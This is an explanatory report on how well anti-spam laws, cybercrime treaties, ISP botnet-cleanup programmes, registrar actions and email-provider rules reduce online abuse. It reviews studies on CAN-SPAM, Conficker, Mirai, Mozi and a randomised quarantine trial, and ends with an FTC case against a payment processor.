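Police could seize booters' domain names because selling attacks is a crime. Such a law also applies to people the police never reach, so it might reduce abuse with less effort than raids. Researchers have looked for this effect in spam volumes before and after new anti-spam laws, and in DDoS attacks on countries that joined a cybercrime treaty.

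### Opt-out and consent

The main American anti-spam law is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which took effect on 1 January 2004. It lets companies send unsolicited advertising if they meet certain conditions. The header, which records where a message came from, must be accurate, and the subject line must not mislead. The sender must label the message as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a working way to opt out, and must stop sending messages within ten business days of an opt-out request. Some violations, such as sending spam through hijacked computers, are crimes. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports maximum penalties of $6 million in fines and five years in prison.

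The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, shares enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act with the Justice Department, other federal regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers. The Act overrides most stricter state laws, and people who receive spam can't sue under it. According to Krebs on Security, critics call it the "YOU-CAN-SPAM Act".

Canada, Australia and the European Union generally require consent instead. Under Canada's law, most of which took effect in July 2014, a business needs the recipient's consent before it sends a commercial message, unless an exception applies. Australia's Spam Act 2003 also requires consent, though a sender can sometimes infer it from an existing relationship. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for a company's own customers. A consent rule makes violations easier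 to prove because a Canadian enforcer can ask the sender to show that the recipient agreed, while an American one has to find something wrong with the message or the opt-out.

### Who complied with CAN-SPAM

Very little spam complied with the American CAN-SPAM Act in 2004. The filtering company MX Logic checked a random sample of 10,000 spam messages every week that year. InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that 0.54 percent complied in July, the lowest month, and 7 percent in December. The increase didn't necessarily help anyone, because compliant spam is still unsolicited.

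Estimates of compliance with the CAN-SPAM Act depend heavily on how researchers choose and judge the messages. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites a study of about 1,100 messages in which 14.3 percent complied six months after the Act took effect, about 26 times MX Logic's figure from around the same time. The same study found only 5.7 percent compliance two years later, so compliance was falling by this measure after rising by MX Logic's. Neither source measured compliance before the Act.

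Spammers had good commercial reasons to ignore the rules. Accurate headers and honest subject lines make spam easier to filter, and honouring opt-outs shortens the mailing list.

The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report to Congress, describes a test of 100 leading online merchants. All of them offered an opt-out, and 89 percent honoured it. Before the Act, 66 percent of opt-out links in commercial email did not work, an FTC official said in Chief Marketer's *FTC*. That earlier figure covers commercial email in general, though, and large retailers may have respected opt-outs all along. The Act probably improved their behaviour, but we can't tell from these two figures by how much.

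### Two ways to test the same law

Low compliance doesn't rule out a fall in spam, since some spammers may have stopped altogether. Kigerl looked for such a fall using 2,071,965 messages sent to spam traps between February 1998 and December 2008. He counted the messages by month and, like the researchers who studied booters, used an interrupted time-series model, with a single break at the start of January 2004.

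Kigerl estimated that spam fell by about 12 percent, well within the normal monthly variation, and concluded that the Act had no observable impact on the amount of spam. But his standard error gives a 95 percent range from a 55 percent fall to a 69 percent rise, so the study could have missed even a large effect. The model uses month-to-month changes, and such a wide range suggests that the estimate depends on only one of them, from December 2003 to January 2004. Such an estimate would miss an effect that grew slowly as courts convicted people.

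The share of messages with an opt-out or a postal address didn't change detectably either. The share with a descriptive subject line fell by about nine percentage points, from an average of 81 percent before the Act. But that decline had begun in early 2002, and Kigerl's software often disagreed with a human reader about which subject lines were descriptive. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl 2010) reports the same results from the same messages, so it isn't independent confirmation.

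Spam traps also can't show whether lawful marketers improved. Nobody uses a trap address to shop or sign up for a newsletter, so the traps mostly receive mail from senders who collect addresses without permission.

In a later dissertation, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (2014), Kigerl criticised simple before-and-after tests for ignoring changes in enforcement. Such tests treat a month with no prosecutions the same as a month with several convictions. He therefore used news reports to record each month's enforcement and extended the sample to 5,490,905 messages, ending in November 2013. His models also controlled for economic and technological trends.

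*Deterring Spammers*, the journal article that followed, tested 13 measures of enforcement. When more trials were under way or more spammers had been convicted, less spam arrived the following month. Long jail terms were also associated with less spam. Fines made no difference, and short detentions were associated with more spam.

The earlier study measured whether spam changed when the Act took effect, and the later one measured whether it changed when courts applied the Act. Both findings can be right, because a law that is rarely enforced may have little effect just by existing.

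The evidence for deterrence is weak. If none of the 13 measures had any real effect, and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. Several measures passed, which makes pure luck less likely, but trials and convictions overlap, so their results aren't independent. News reports are also an imperfect record of enforcement. Even if enforcement did reduce spam, it may have done so by jailing a few large senders rather than by deterring others.

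The result for short detentions is the most doubtful. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, suggests that brief detentions embolden spammers by making the punishment look trivial. But the number of detentions and the total days detained tend to rise together, and a regression can easily give two such measures opposite signs by chance.

Kigerl argues that fines fail because many spammers earn enough to pay them. Fines may also fail because spammers never pay them. In a separate report on rewards for informants, the FTC named collecting money as one of three main hurdles in spam cases, along with finding the spammer and proving responsibility.

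Kigerl recommends longer prison sentences, but his results support bringing more cases at least as strongly. Bringing more cases would also fit the research on ordinary crime, where the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He also proposes letting recipients sue spammers, because the FTC lacks money and internet providers have little to gain from pursuing them.

### Better filters as the rival explanation

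The FTC told Congress in December 2005 that the CAN-SPAM Act was effective. It reported that spam volume was levelling off and that less spam was reaching inboxes. AOL said its members had received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

But the report attributes the fall in spam reaching inboxes to "enhanced anti-spam technologies". The FTC also claimed in a press release that law enforcement had deterred spammers, but Mark (2005) reported that the agency admitted filters might explain more of the decline than the Act did.

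Better filters alone can greatly reduce the spam that reaches people. If spammers keep sending someone 100 messages a day and the filter goes from blocking 50 percent of them to blocking 90 percent, the number that get through falls from 50 to 10. Even if the spammers responded by sending 150, only 15 would get through.

Filtering improved a great deal in those years. Some providers told the FTC that they now refused more than 80 percent of incoming email as soon as a machine tried to connect, because it was clearly spam. Others limited how much mail their customers could send. One reported that this limit, along with blocking a channel that infected computers used to send mail directly, had almost eliminated spam from such computers on its network.

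Spam's share of email hardly changed in the year and a half after the Act passed. Figures from the security company MessageLabs, which the FTC cites, put it at 63 percent in late December 2003 and 65 percent in July 2005. The share rose until July 2004 and then fell, so the decline that the FTC welcomed only brought it back to about where it started. Spam might have grown further without the Act, but these figures can't show whether it would have.

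### Canada's consent law

In the year after Canada's anti-spam law took effect, spam sent from Canada fell by 37 percent and total email in the country fell by 29 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada* reports these figures from Cloudmark, an email security company. Cloudmark thinks total email fell because much ordinary marketing didn't meet the law's consent requirement.

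Americans received much of the benefit, since 78 percent of the spam sent from Canada went to the United States. Canadians got 53 percent of their spam from the United States, where senders didn't need consent.

MarTech's *Sad To See You Go* reports that the share of Canadians' email classed as spam did not change significantly, and takes this as a sign that the law hadn't protected them. But if their total email fell by 29 percent and the share stayed the same, Canadians received about 29 percent less spam and about 29 percent less other email, some of which they may have wanted. One company gained 83 percent fewer Canadian subscribers than a year earlier.

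The study compared Canada only with its own past, so it can't show how much of the change the law caused. Soon after the law took effect, Cloudmark's *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)* found no significant decrease in the spam that users reported worldwide. A later drop could reflect slow adjustment to the law or something unrelated.

The government's longer-term evidence is worse. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible, says on its web page *Canada's anti-spam legislation* that spam fell from 90 percent of the world's email in 2015 to 45.1 percent in 2021, and partly credits such laws. But the Canadian Chamber of Commerce put the 2015 figure at 54 percent, according to a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca. If that is right, the share fell by about nine percentage points, not 45.

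Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2018) concluded that it was too early to judge the law's impact and that there was little data to judge it with. The government had allocated about $69 million over seven years, and the agencies had completed 36 investigations. That is about $1.9 million per investigation, though the money also paid for education, a spam reporting centre and several years of preparation. The law would have let spam recipients sue from July 2017, but the government suspended that provision before it took effect.

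### Computer misuse laws and treaties

Anti-spam laws regulate messages, while computer misuse laws prohibit breaking into or damaging computers, which covers most of what a botnet operator does. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bans accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to do, and covers damage caused by malicious code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 protects computers against unauthorised access and modification.

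A national law is of limited use if the offender lives abroad. The Budapest Convention of 2001 therefore requires its parties to outlaw similar conduct, adopt similar investigative powers and help one another with investigations, as Vatis explains in *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*. One party can, for example, ask another to preserve computer records before a provider deletes them. The convention had 78 parties as of January 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025).

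*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, by Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), is the best statistical study of the treaty. It covers DDoS attacks with forged sender addresses in 106 countries, on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. In those years, 23 of the countries joined the treaty, 46 passed only their own cybercrime laws, and 37 did neither. Hui and colleagues recorded when each law took effect, which helped them separate the treaty's influence from that of national laws.

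Attacks fell by an average of 11.8 percent in countries that enforced the treaty, according to a summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2017). In countries that joined without reservations, accepting every provision, attacks fell by as much as 68.7 percent. The 12 countries that joined with reservations saw no decline. Reservations about preserving data for other countries particularly mattered, which suggests that attackers care whether police forces cooperate. However, countries willing to accept the whole treaty may also have had better police or better-protected networks.

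Some of the attacks moved to countries that didn't enforce the treaty, where attacks increased. Even a small increase there could cancel the benefit. If every country started with 100 attacks, a fall of 11.8 percent in 23 countries would prevent about 271, and a rise of only 3.3 percent in the other 83 would add about as many. Displacement also exaggerates the treaty's effect when the two groups are compared directly, because an attack that moves from an enforcing country to a non-enforcing one lowers the first group's count and raises the second's without changing the world total.

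Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum. Some users compared penalties by country and advised routing attacks through places whose police wouldn't cooperate. Others thought the law didn't matter because nobody ever got caught. The posts show that some potential attackers thought about foreign law, but not how many acted on it.

*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25 percent. Both studies use data from before booters became common, so the results may not apply to today's attacks.

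Reservations are an issue again with the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, also called the Hanoi Convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it, though not the United States. Only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Hui and colleagues' findings suggest that wide membership would achieve little if many members opted out of cooperation.

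The treaty's members will also need rules for their meetings. Governments failed to agree on these in January 2026, partly because they disagreed about the role of outside organisations, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

### How many offenders face prosecution

Deterrence depends on the chance of prosecution, but nobody knows that chance even roughly. American authorities and internet providers brought more than 50 cases in the first two years of CAN-SPAM. Kigerl cites a 2008 estimate that spammers sent 120 billion messages a day. The chance of a case per message was practically zero, but one spammer can send billions of messages, so the chance per spammer was much higher. If the cases involved 50 different spammers, that chance was 10 percent with 500 active spammers and 1 percent with 5,000. In the earlier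 example of a botnet operator, the threat of prison deterred at 10 percent but not at 1 percent.

Kigerl also cites a 2006 estimate that the authorities catch only 5 percent of malware writers and other cybercriminals. Any such figure requires a guess at how many escaped notice. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (2020) points out that countries don't even agree on what counts as cybercrime. It describes the arrest of three members of Fin7, a group that had attacked more than 100 American companies. A researcher could count that case as three offenders, one gang or more than 100 offences.

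Recent figures on booters have the same problem. The 75,000 users whom police targeted in April 2026 equal about 2.5 percent of the three million accounts in the seized databases. But only 15 and 23 percent of registered users had paid at the two PayPal-accepting booters mentioned earlier. If that holds for the three million accounts, the 75,000 would be between 11 and 17 percent of paying customers. The true share would be higher still if some people had several accounts. None of these percentages is a prosecution rate, because targeted users are not necessarily prosecuted.

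### What the laws make possible, and what they cost

A law can be useful even if it has no measurable effect on the amount of abuse. Investigators usually can't get a warrant to seize a server unless the law makes the conduct a crime, and extradition normally requires it to be a crime in both countries. In 2000, prosecutors in the Philippines dropped charges against the suspected author of the ILOVEYOU worm, which had infected computers around the world, because the country had no law against releasing one. Laws can also support civil suits, as when Microsoft used CAN-SPAM in 2004 to sue a hosting service that promised to protect spammers from legal action.

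Joe Jerome of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Krebs on Security that CAN-SPAM had largely failed against malicious spammers but had been "incredibly important in creating a baseline for commercial email senders".

Broad computer misuse laws can also cover people who look for security flaws to get them fixed. In Britain, a researcher who checks whether a stranger's router still accepts its factory password may commit an offence, even if the aim is to warn the owner. This legal risk discourages research that could keep such devices out of botnets. How much research is lost is hard to measure, because researchers who drop a project for legal reasons rarely say so publicly.

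The United States has reduced this risk somewhat. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to use a database don't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

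The Hanoi Convention has revived the concern internationally. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the treaty, argues that the convention would weaken important security tools and help authoritarian governments suppress dissent.

British security companies have long campaigned for a legal defence for researchers, and the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one. In July 2026 two police chiefs called for new powers against offenders, known as Cybercrime Risk Orders, citing the prosecution over a hack of Transport for London, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*.

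## Internet providers, registrars and cleanup programmes compared

Convictions and takedowns usually don't remove the malware from victims' devices, and most owners don't know it is there. Their internet providers can find out about the infection, know who the owners are and can cut off their connections, so governments have long wanted providers to do more. To test how much providers achieve, researchers have compared companies and countries and, in a few cases, run randomised trials.

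### Where the infected computers are

Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues made the first large comparison in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*. They used a spam trap that received 63 billion messages from about 138 million internet addresses between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent an estimated 80 to 90 percent of spam then, so an address that sent spam to the trap probably had at least one infected machine behind it. The researchers matched these addresses to 200 internet providers in 40 countries.

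Fifty internet providers accounted for more than half of the infected addresses worldwide, and ten of those accounted for about 30 percent. The next 150 added eight percentage points. Estimates of the total number of providers ranged from 4,000 to 100,000, so a regulator could reach most infected machines through a small fraction of them. The 50 were also mostly large, well-known companies, which are easier to regulate than thousands of small, short-lived ones.

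This concentration is less useful than the one among spammers' banks, because a botnet operator can use whatever computers the malware infects. If one provider cleaned up its whole network, the operator could cheaply buy infected computers elsewhere. Cleanup has to cover many providers before it raises an operator's costs much.

Providers with more customers had more infections, but among providers of similar size, the number of infected addresses typically varied a hundredfold. Some of that variation could reflect national conditions, such as how many people use pirated software. Even within the United States or Germany, however, providers of similar size differed by a factor of ten or more.

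Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that providers have considerable freedom to decide how much they do about botnets. Providers in the same country face the same laws, similar competition and the same attackers. If those conditions determined their efforts, their results should be similar. Poor results also tended to last. The same 28 providers ranked among the worst 50 by infected addresses per customer in all four years.

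Some of the variation could come from how the researchers counted. If a provider gives each customer a new address every day, one infected computer can look like 365 in a year, while another provider's customers may keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with daily averages and spam volume, and found the same patterns. They could not fully correct for providers that block the channel infected computers use to send mail directly. Blocking it hides the computers from a spam trap without cleaning them. In several cases, spam from such a provider returned to its old level within about a month because the malware switched to sending through the provider's own mail servers.

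The study also didn't record what each provider did about infections, so the link between results and providers' choices is an inference. But the data didn't support two obvious explanations for poor results. Providers that earned less per customer did no worse than others, and large providers did slightly better per customer than small ones. Security experts had expected large providers to do worse, because other networks can't realistically block a very large provider's traffic. Membership of the Budapest Convention, which Hui and colleagues linked to fewer DDoS attacks, also made no clear difference once the study accounted for other factors.

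Many providers were probably doing very little. One provider with over four million customers had told two of the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 customers a month. If just 1 percent of its customers had an infected computer, that would be over 40,000 people.

### Conficker and the national centres

Several governments tried to increase these efforts by supporting national anti-botnet centres. A centre typically collects data on infected machines, passes it to internet providers so they can warn customers, and offers removal tools or a telephone helpline. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined whether countries with such centres got rid of the Conficker worm faster.

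Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Infected computers checked 250 new domain names a day for orders, and those with a later version checked 50,000. Companies and researchers formed a working group that registered or blocked these names, and within months the operators had lost control of most of the botnet. The worm kept spreading by itself until around the end of 2010, when it ran out of vulnerable computers. After that, the number of infections mainly depended on how fast people cleaned or replaced their machines. In most botnets, however, the operator keeps infecting new machines, which makes cleanup hard to measure.

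Asghari and colleagues described the decline in each of 62 countries with the formula

N = H × e^(−γt),

where H is the number of infections at the peak, t the number of weeks since then, and γ the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37 percent a year. At that rate it takes about a year and a half to halve them. The slowest countries managed about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50. Six years after the working group's intervention, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

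Six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had a national cleanup centre by late 2011. Conficker did not decline noticeably faster in these countries than elsewhere. If the centres had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one more than half the time (p = 0.54). With only six such countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Conficker was also an awkward test of the German centre, whose staff said much of the country's response to it came before the centre opened in 2010.

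Countries differed much more in the height of the peak, and these differences were easier to explain. Software piracy and a country's general level of computer use and skills together accounted for 78 percent of the variation, after adjustment for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, so they miss security fixes. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend giving security updates to everyone by default, including people who haven't paid.

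The owners of the remaining infected machines were hard to reach. In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than the average user to replace or upgrade them.

### Why providers differ and national programmes don't

Van Eeten and colleagues found very large differences between providers, while Asghari and colleagues found no benefit from the national centres meant to help providers. One reason for the difference is that the first study compared how many infections providers had, while the second compared how fast infections disappeared. A provider that acts early may have few infections, but the remaining ones belong to customers who ignore every warning, so they may last as long as infections at other providers.

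The experience of two North American providers fits this explanation. Both told Asghari and colleagues that they had warned customers about Conficker, but that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. Yet both providers had done well at the peak. Finland, where providers, the telecoms regulator and the national security team had cooperated on cleanup since 2005, also had consistently low infection rates.

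Providers also had less reason to act against Conficker than against spam. When a provider's customers send spam, other companies put the provider's addresses on blocklists, and customers whose mail no longer arrives call to complain. An abandoned worm like Conficker causes neither problem. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers had received the Conficker data, but the providers may have decided that the infections weren't worth the expense. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because a machine with Conficker is open to other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data, or 6 percent counting only addresses that appeared in both on the same day.

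Figures from the Netherlands hint at what determined providers could do. In 2010, 72 percent of Dutch Conficker infections were on the networks of consumer internet providers. By 2013, the share had fallen to 37 percent, which means that the ratio of infections on those networks to infections elsewhere in the country fell by about three-quarters. In countries without a national programme, the providers' share fell only from 81 to 75 percent. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own cleanup programmes at the time, but the figures can't show that these caused the difference.

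A provider's own efforts may well matter, but if a centre only forwards data, the provider can ignore it. Both studies are consistent with this interpretation, though neither tested it directly.

*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) again found large differences between providers. It covered 342 providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020 and counted infections with Mirai, malware that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices, often by trying factory passwords. The number of subscribers explained 55 percent of the variation in infections, but providers of similar size could still differ a thousandfold.

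The researchers also compared two strategies. Many providers had closed off the network services that Mirai uses to break into devices, but this had no statistically significant effect on infections. General cleanup looked more promising. The quarter of providers that had most reduced infections with ordinary computer malware had 29 percent fewer Mirai infections than the quarter that had done worst. When the researchers ranked providers by their success against other malware on household devices, the difference was 48 percent.

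But this is a correlation between one kind of infection and another. Noroozian and colleagues could not see what the providers did or separate it from what the customers did. If many customers replaced their old equipment, every kind of infection would fall without any effort by the provider.

### Mozi, a botnet that outlived its takedown

Conficker shrank as people replaced their computers, but Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and other household devices, hardly seems to be shrinking. It appeared in 2019, and in late 2023 someone sent an update that removed the malware from infected devices. Nobody has established whether the botnet's creators or the Chinese authorities sent it.

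The update clearly didn't eliminate the botnet, although news reports widely described the operation as a complete takedown. Nearly two years after the operation, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had counted around 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different methods, so these counts can't show exactly how much the update achieved.

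Mozi survives because it needs no operator to spread. Every infected device searches the internet for vulnerable ones and copies the malware to them, so there is no central download server to seize. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so new ones must constantly replace those that disappear. The newest flaw that Mozi exploits dates from 2022, and most of the others are much older. Apparently enough devices with these flaws remain in use, or come into use, to keep the number of infections steady.

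A single provider can also make a visible difference. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at Cyber Internet Services, a Pakistani company, jumped from four to 1,014. The malware had not changed, so Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old devices.

The researchers saw no new versions of Mozi and no new commands, so probably nobody is actively managing it. The old commands still circulate, however, and its creators might be able to take control again. The network depends on a small group of long-lived devices. 83 devices, or 0.02 percent of the total, were on the peer lists of 71 percent of the other devices at some point. Removing these 83 might interrupt communication within the botnet, but the remaining devices could presumably still infect others one by one.

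Devices in the Mozi botnet are hard to count, because several can share one internet address and some never contacted the researchers' sensors. Even so, Mozi shows that cleanup may not last, because a device can be infected again if its security flaw isn't fixed.

### A randomised trial of quarantine

The comparisons so far are limited because providers that make more effort may also have different customers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by working with a European provider that randomly assigned customers with Mirai-infected devices to different treatments.

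The provider put 40 customers in quarantine. When they tried to browse the web, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could reach only 41 approved websites, such as online banks and suppliers of antivirus software. They could release themselves by stating on a form what they had done about the infection, unless they had already been in quarantine twice within 30 days. Another 40 customers received the same information by email only, and a control group of 43 received no notice for two weeks.

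Çetin and colleagues checked whether each customer's device was still scanning for other devices to infect. Because an infected device could go quiet for a few days, they kept watching for three more weeks and reclassified a device as infected if it reappeared. They also followed three groups that the provider had not assigned at random.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
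|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (random) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (random) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (random) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with an older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Customers of a cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The study needed a randomly assigned control group because most of the devices would have become clean anyway. Without one, the provider could have claimed a 92 percent success rate, although 74 percent of the customers who got no help also ended up with clean devices. If the researchers had compared the quarantined households with the business customers instead, quarantine would have appeared to add 34 percentage points, but the businesses had different equipment and probably switched it off less often. Random assignment spreads such differences across the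 groups by chance, and quarantine added 18 points when those groups were compared.

The groups were small, so the true benefit could plausibly be from about 3 to 33 percentage points. Quarantine also worked faster. After five days, 88 percent of the quarantined customers had a clean device, compared with 60 percent of the control group.

Email made no measurable difference. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the interviews suggest why there might be none. Only half of the email group remembered the message, and some of those who did thought it might be a fraud. Nearly everyone in the quarantine group remembered the warning, though many misunderstood it. About a third ran an antivirus program on their computer, which can't clean a camera or a router, but around 40 percent also disconnected a device, which does work.

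Few customers caught Mirai again after getting rid of it, and Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations without finding a satisfactory one. Mirai usually disappears when a device restarts, which helps explain why so many customers got rid of it without a warning. But when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in their laboratory, six caught the malware again within an hour, the fastest in under two minutes. By contrast, only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group had another infection in the following five months.

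The trial also shows why few providers might want to copy it. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got an email. A provider with 40,000 infected customers, as in the earlier example, could expect about 20,000 calls if it quarantined them all. Eighteen customers in the group of 97 said the quarantine stopped them from working, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the calls and loses any customers who leave, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the infected devices would otherwise have attacked.

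Even this provider reached only some of its infected customers. It relied on reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, which on a typical day covered about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected.

### Warning the companies that host hacked websites

Warnings work better when they go to a company with staff to handle them. Criminals often break into ordinary websites to spread malware, and volunteers and security companies report these sites to the owners and hosting companies. The recipients usually have no legal duty to respond.

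In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested malware reports in an experiment. After 16 days, 62 percent of the websites reported in detail were clean, compared with 45 percent of those not reported. Sending a short report without details worked about as well as sending none, and a second report from another source didn't help.

Busy hosting companies might pay more attention to a sender they trust. *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2015) tested this by randomly assigning 486 websites hacked by the Asprox botnet to four groups. Detailed reports for three of the groups each came from a different sender: a private Gmail account, a Dutch university or StopBadware, a well-known anti-malware organisation. The fourth group was a control.

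The botnet changed its methods halfway through, so the researchers analysed two periods separately. In the first, 35 percent of the control websites were clean after 16 days, compared with 65 to 81 percent of the reported ones. In the second, when the malware was harder to find, 26 percent of the control websites and 44 to 49 percent of the reported ones were clean. Who sent the report made no significant difference. StopBadware had the best result in the first period, but each group had only about 20 websites, so that could easily be chance.

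The hosting companies probably did most of the cleanup, since 173 of the 240 messages to website owners bounced. As with internet providers, some hosts did far more than others. InMotion, an American company, cleaned all 14 of its infected websites in the study, while the French company OVH cleaned eight of 38. The numbers are small, and the study did not examine why the companies differed.

### Registrars and ICANN's duty to act

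Registrars can suspend a domain name or refuse to sell it. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu et al., 2011) studied one measure of each kind. In December 2009, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain began to require paperwork from anyone who wanted a name. Spammers had been buying .cn names in large numbers, and they soon switched to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. The rule therefore protected .cn more than it protected people who receive spam, and it made registration harder for lawful customers.

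The other measure affected only domain names that someone had complained about. In 2010 eNom, a large American registrar, agreed to act on reports of illegal pharmacies from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. This spared lawful customers the paperwork, but a pharmacy that lost its name at eNom could buy a new one from another registrar.

A rule that binds all registrars could make this harder. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, accredits registrars and can withdraw their accreditation. Since April 2024 its contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have good evidence that a customer is using a domain name for phishing, malware or a botnet. Spam counts only if it is used to deliver one of these.

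ICANN reported opening 192 investigations in the first six months, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names and the removal of over 350 phishing websites. These figures count enforcement actions and don't measure whether abuse fell.

More recent data suggest that much abuse continues. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus linked more domain names registered through PDR alone to command servers than ICANN's investigations had taken offline across all registrars in their first six months. The duty also doesn't cover country endings such as .ru and .cn, which have their own rules, so abusers can still use those instead.

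### Rules for bulk senders

Email companies are less affected when spammers move elsewhere, because any message to their users must still pass through their servers. In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo introduced rules for bulk senders, which Gmail defines as anyone who sends its users more than about 5,000 messages a day. These senders must use authentication standards that let the receiving server check which domain a message really comes from. They must also include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing messages and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer email services in May 2025.

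Some of these requirements resemble those of the CAN-SPAM Act, which most spammers ignored. To enforce the Act, the FTC had to find a sender and bring a case, while Gmail can check every message automatically and delay or reject those that break its rules. A lawful business that depends on email needs to reach Gmail's users, so it has a strong reason to comply.

Google says its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 percent. That is good evidence that senders adopted the authentication standards, but weaker evidence that spam declined. Authentication makes it harder to impersonate a bank, for example, but a spammer can still buy a cheap domain name and authenticate messages from it. The figure also combines spam that stopped with lawful mail whose senders corrected their settings.

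Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because only the email companies see all the messages they receive, reject and filter. A useful test would compare how much unwanted mail reached users before and after the rules, and how many lawful messages the companies rejected by mistake. Spam trap data could help estimate the unwanted mail, but it doesn't measure what a particular company's filters let through. Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of the world's email isn't enough either, since it covers mail to many companies that never adopted these rules.

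## Court and regulatory cases against companies that served abusers

Gmail has its own reasons to refuse spam, but many other companies that abusers depend on have no such reason to turn them away, because abusers pay fees like any other customer. Governments have sued some of these companies and imposed legal duties on whole industries. The standard of liability determines how careful a company needs to be.

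Suppose a payment processor is considering 1,000 new online shops. Ten are frauds, and each will take $100,000 from its customers. A background check costs $50 per shop and would catch eight of the ten. If the law gives the processor immunity, it owes nothing for its clients' fraud, so it has no financial reason to check. If the processor is liable for what it knew or should have known, it runs the check, rejects the eight and owes nothing for the two it couldn't have detected. Under strict liability, it must repay the victims of those two, however careful it was.

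| Standard | Does it check? | Profit if each shop brings in $500 | Profit if each shop brings in $200 | Losses left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No | $500,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Knew or should have known | Yes | $446,000 | $148,400 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $246,000 | −$51,600 | None |

Strict liability protects customers best, and the processor still makes money at $500 a shop. At $200 a shop, it loses about $52 on each one it accepts, so it would have to raise its price or reject every shop, including the 990 honest ones.

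### Nuvei and the knowledge requirement

In September 2026 the FTC adopted the middle standard in a case against Nuvei, a Canadian payment company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Nuvei processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a tech-support scam. Reimage showed people fake virus warnings, often made to look like messages from Microsoft, and sold them repair software for $30 to $60. Buyers then called a toll-free number, where a salesperson took control of their computer, claimed to find more problems and sold them a service plan for hundreds of dollars.

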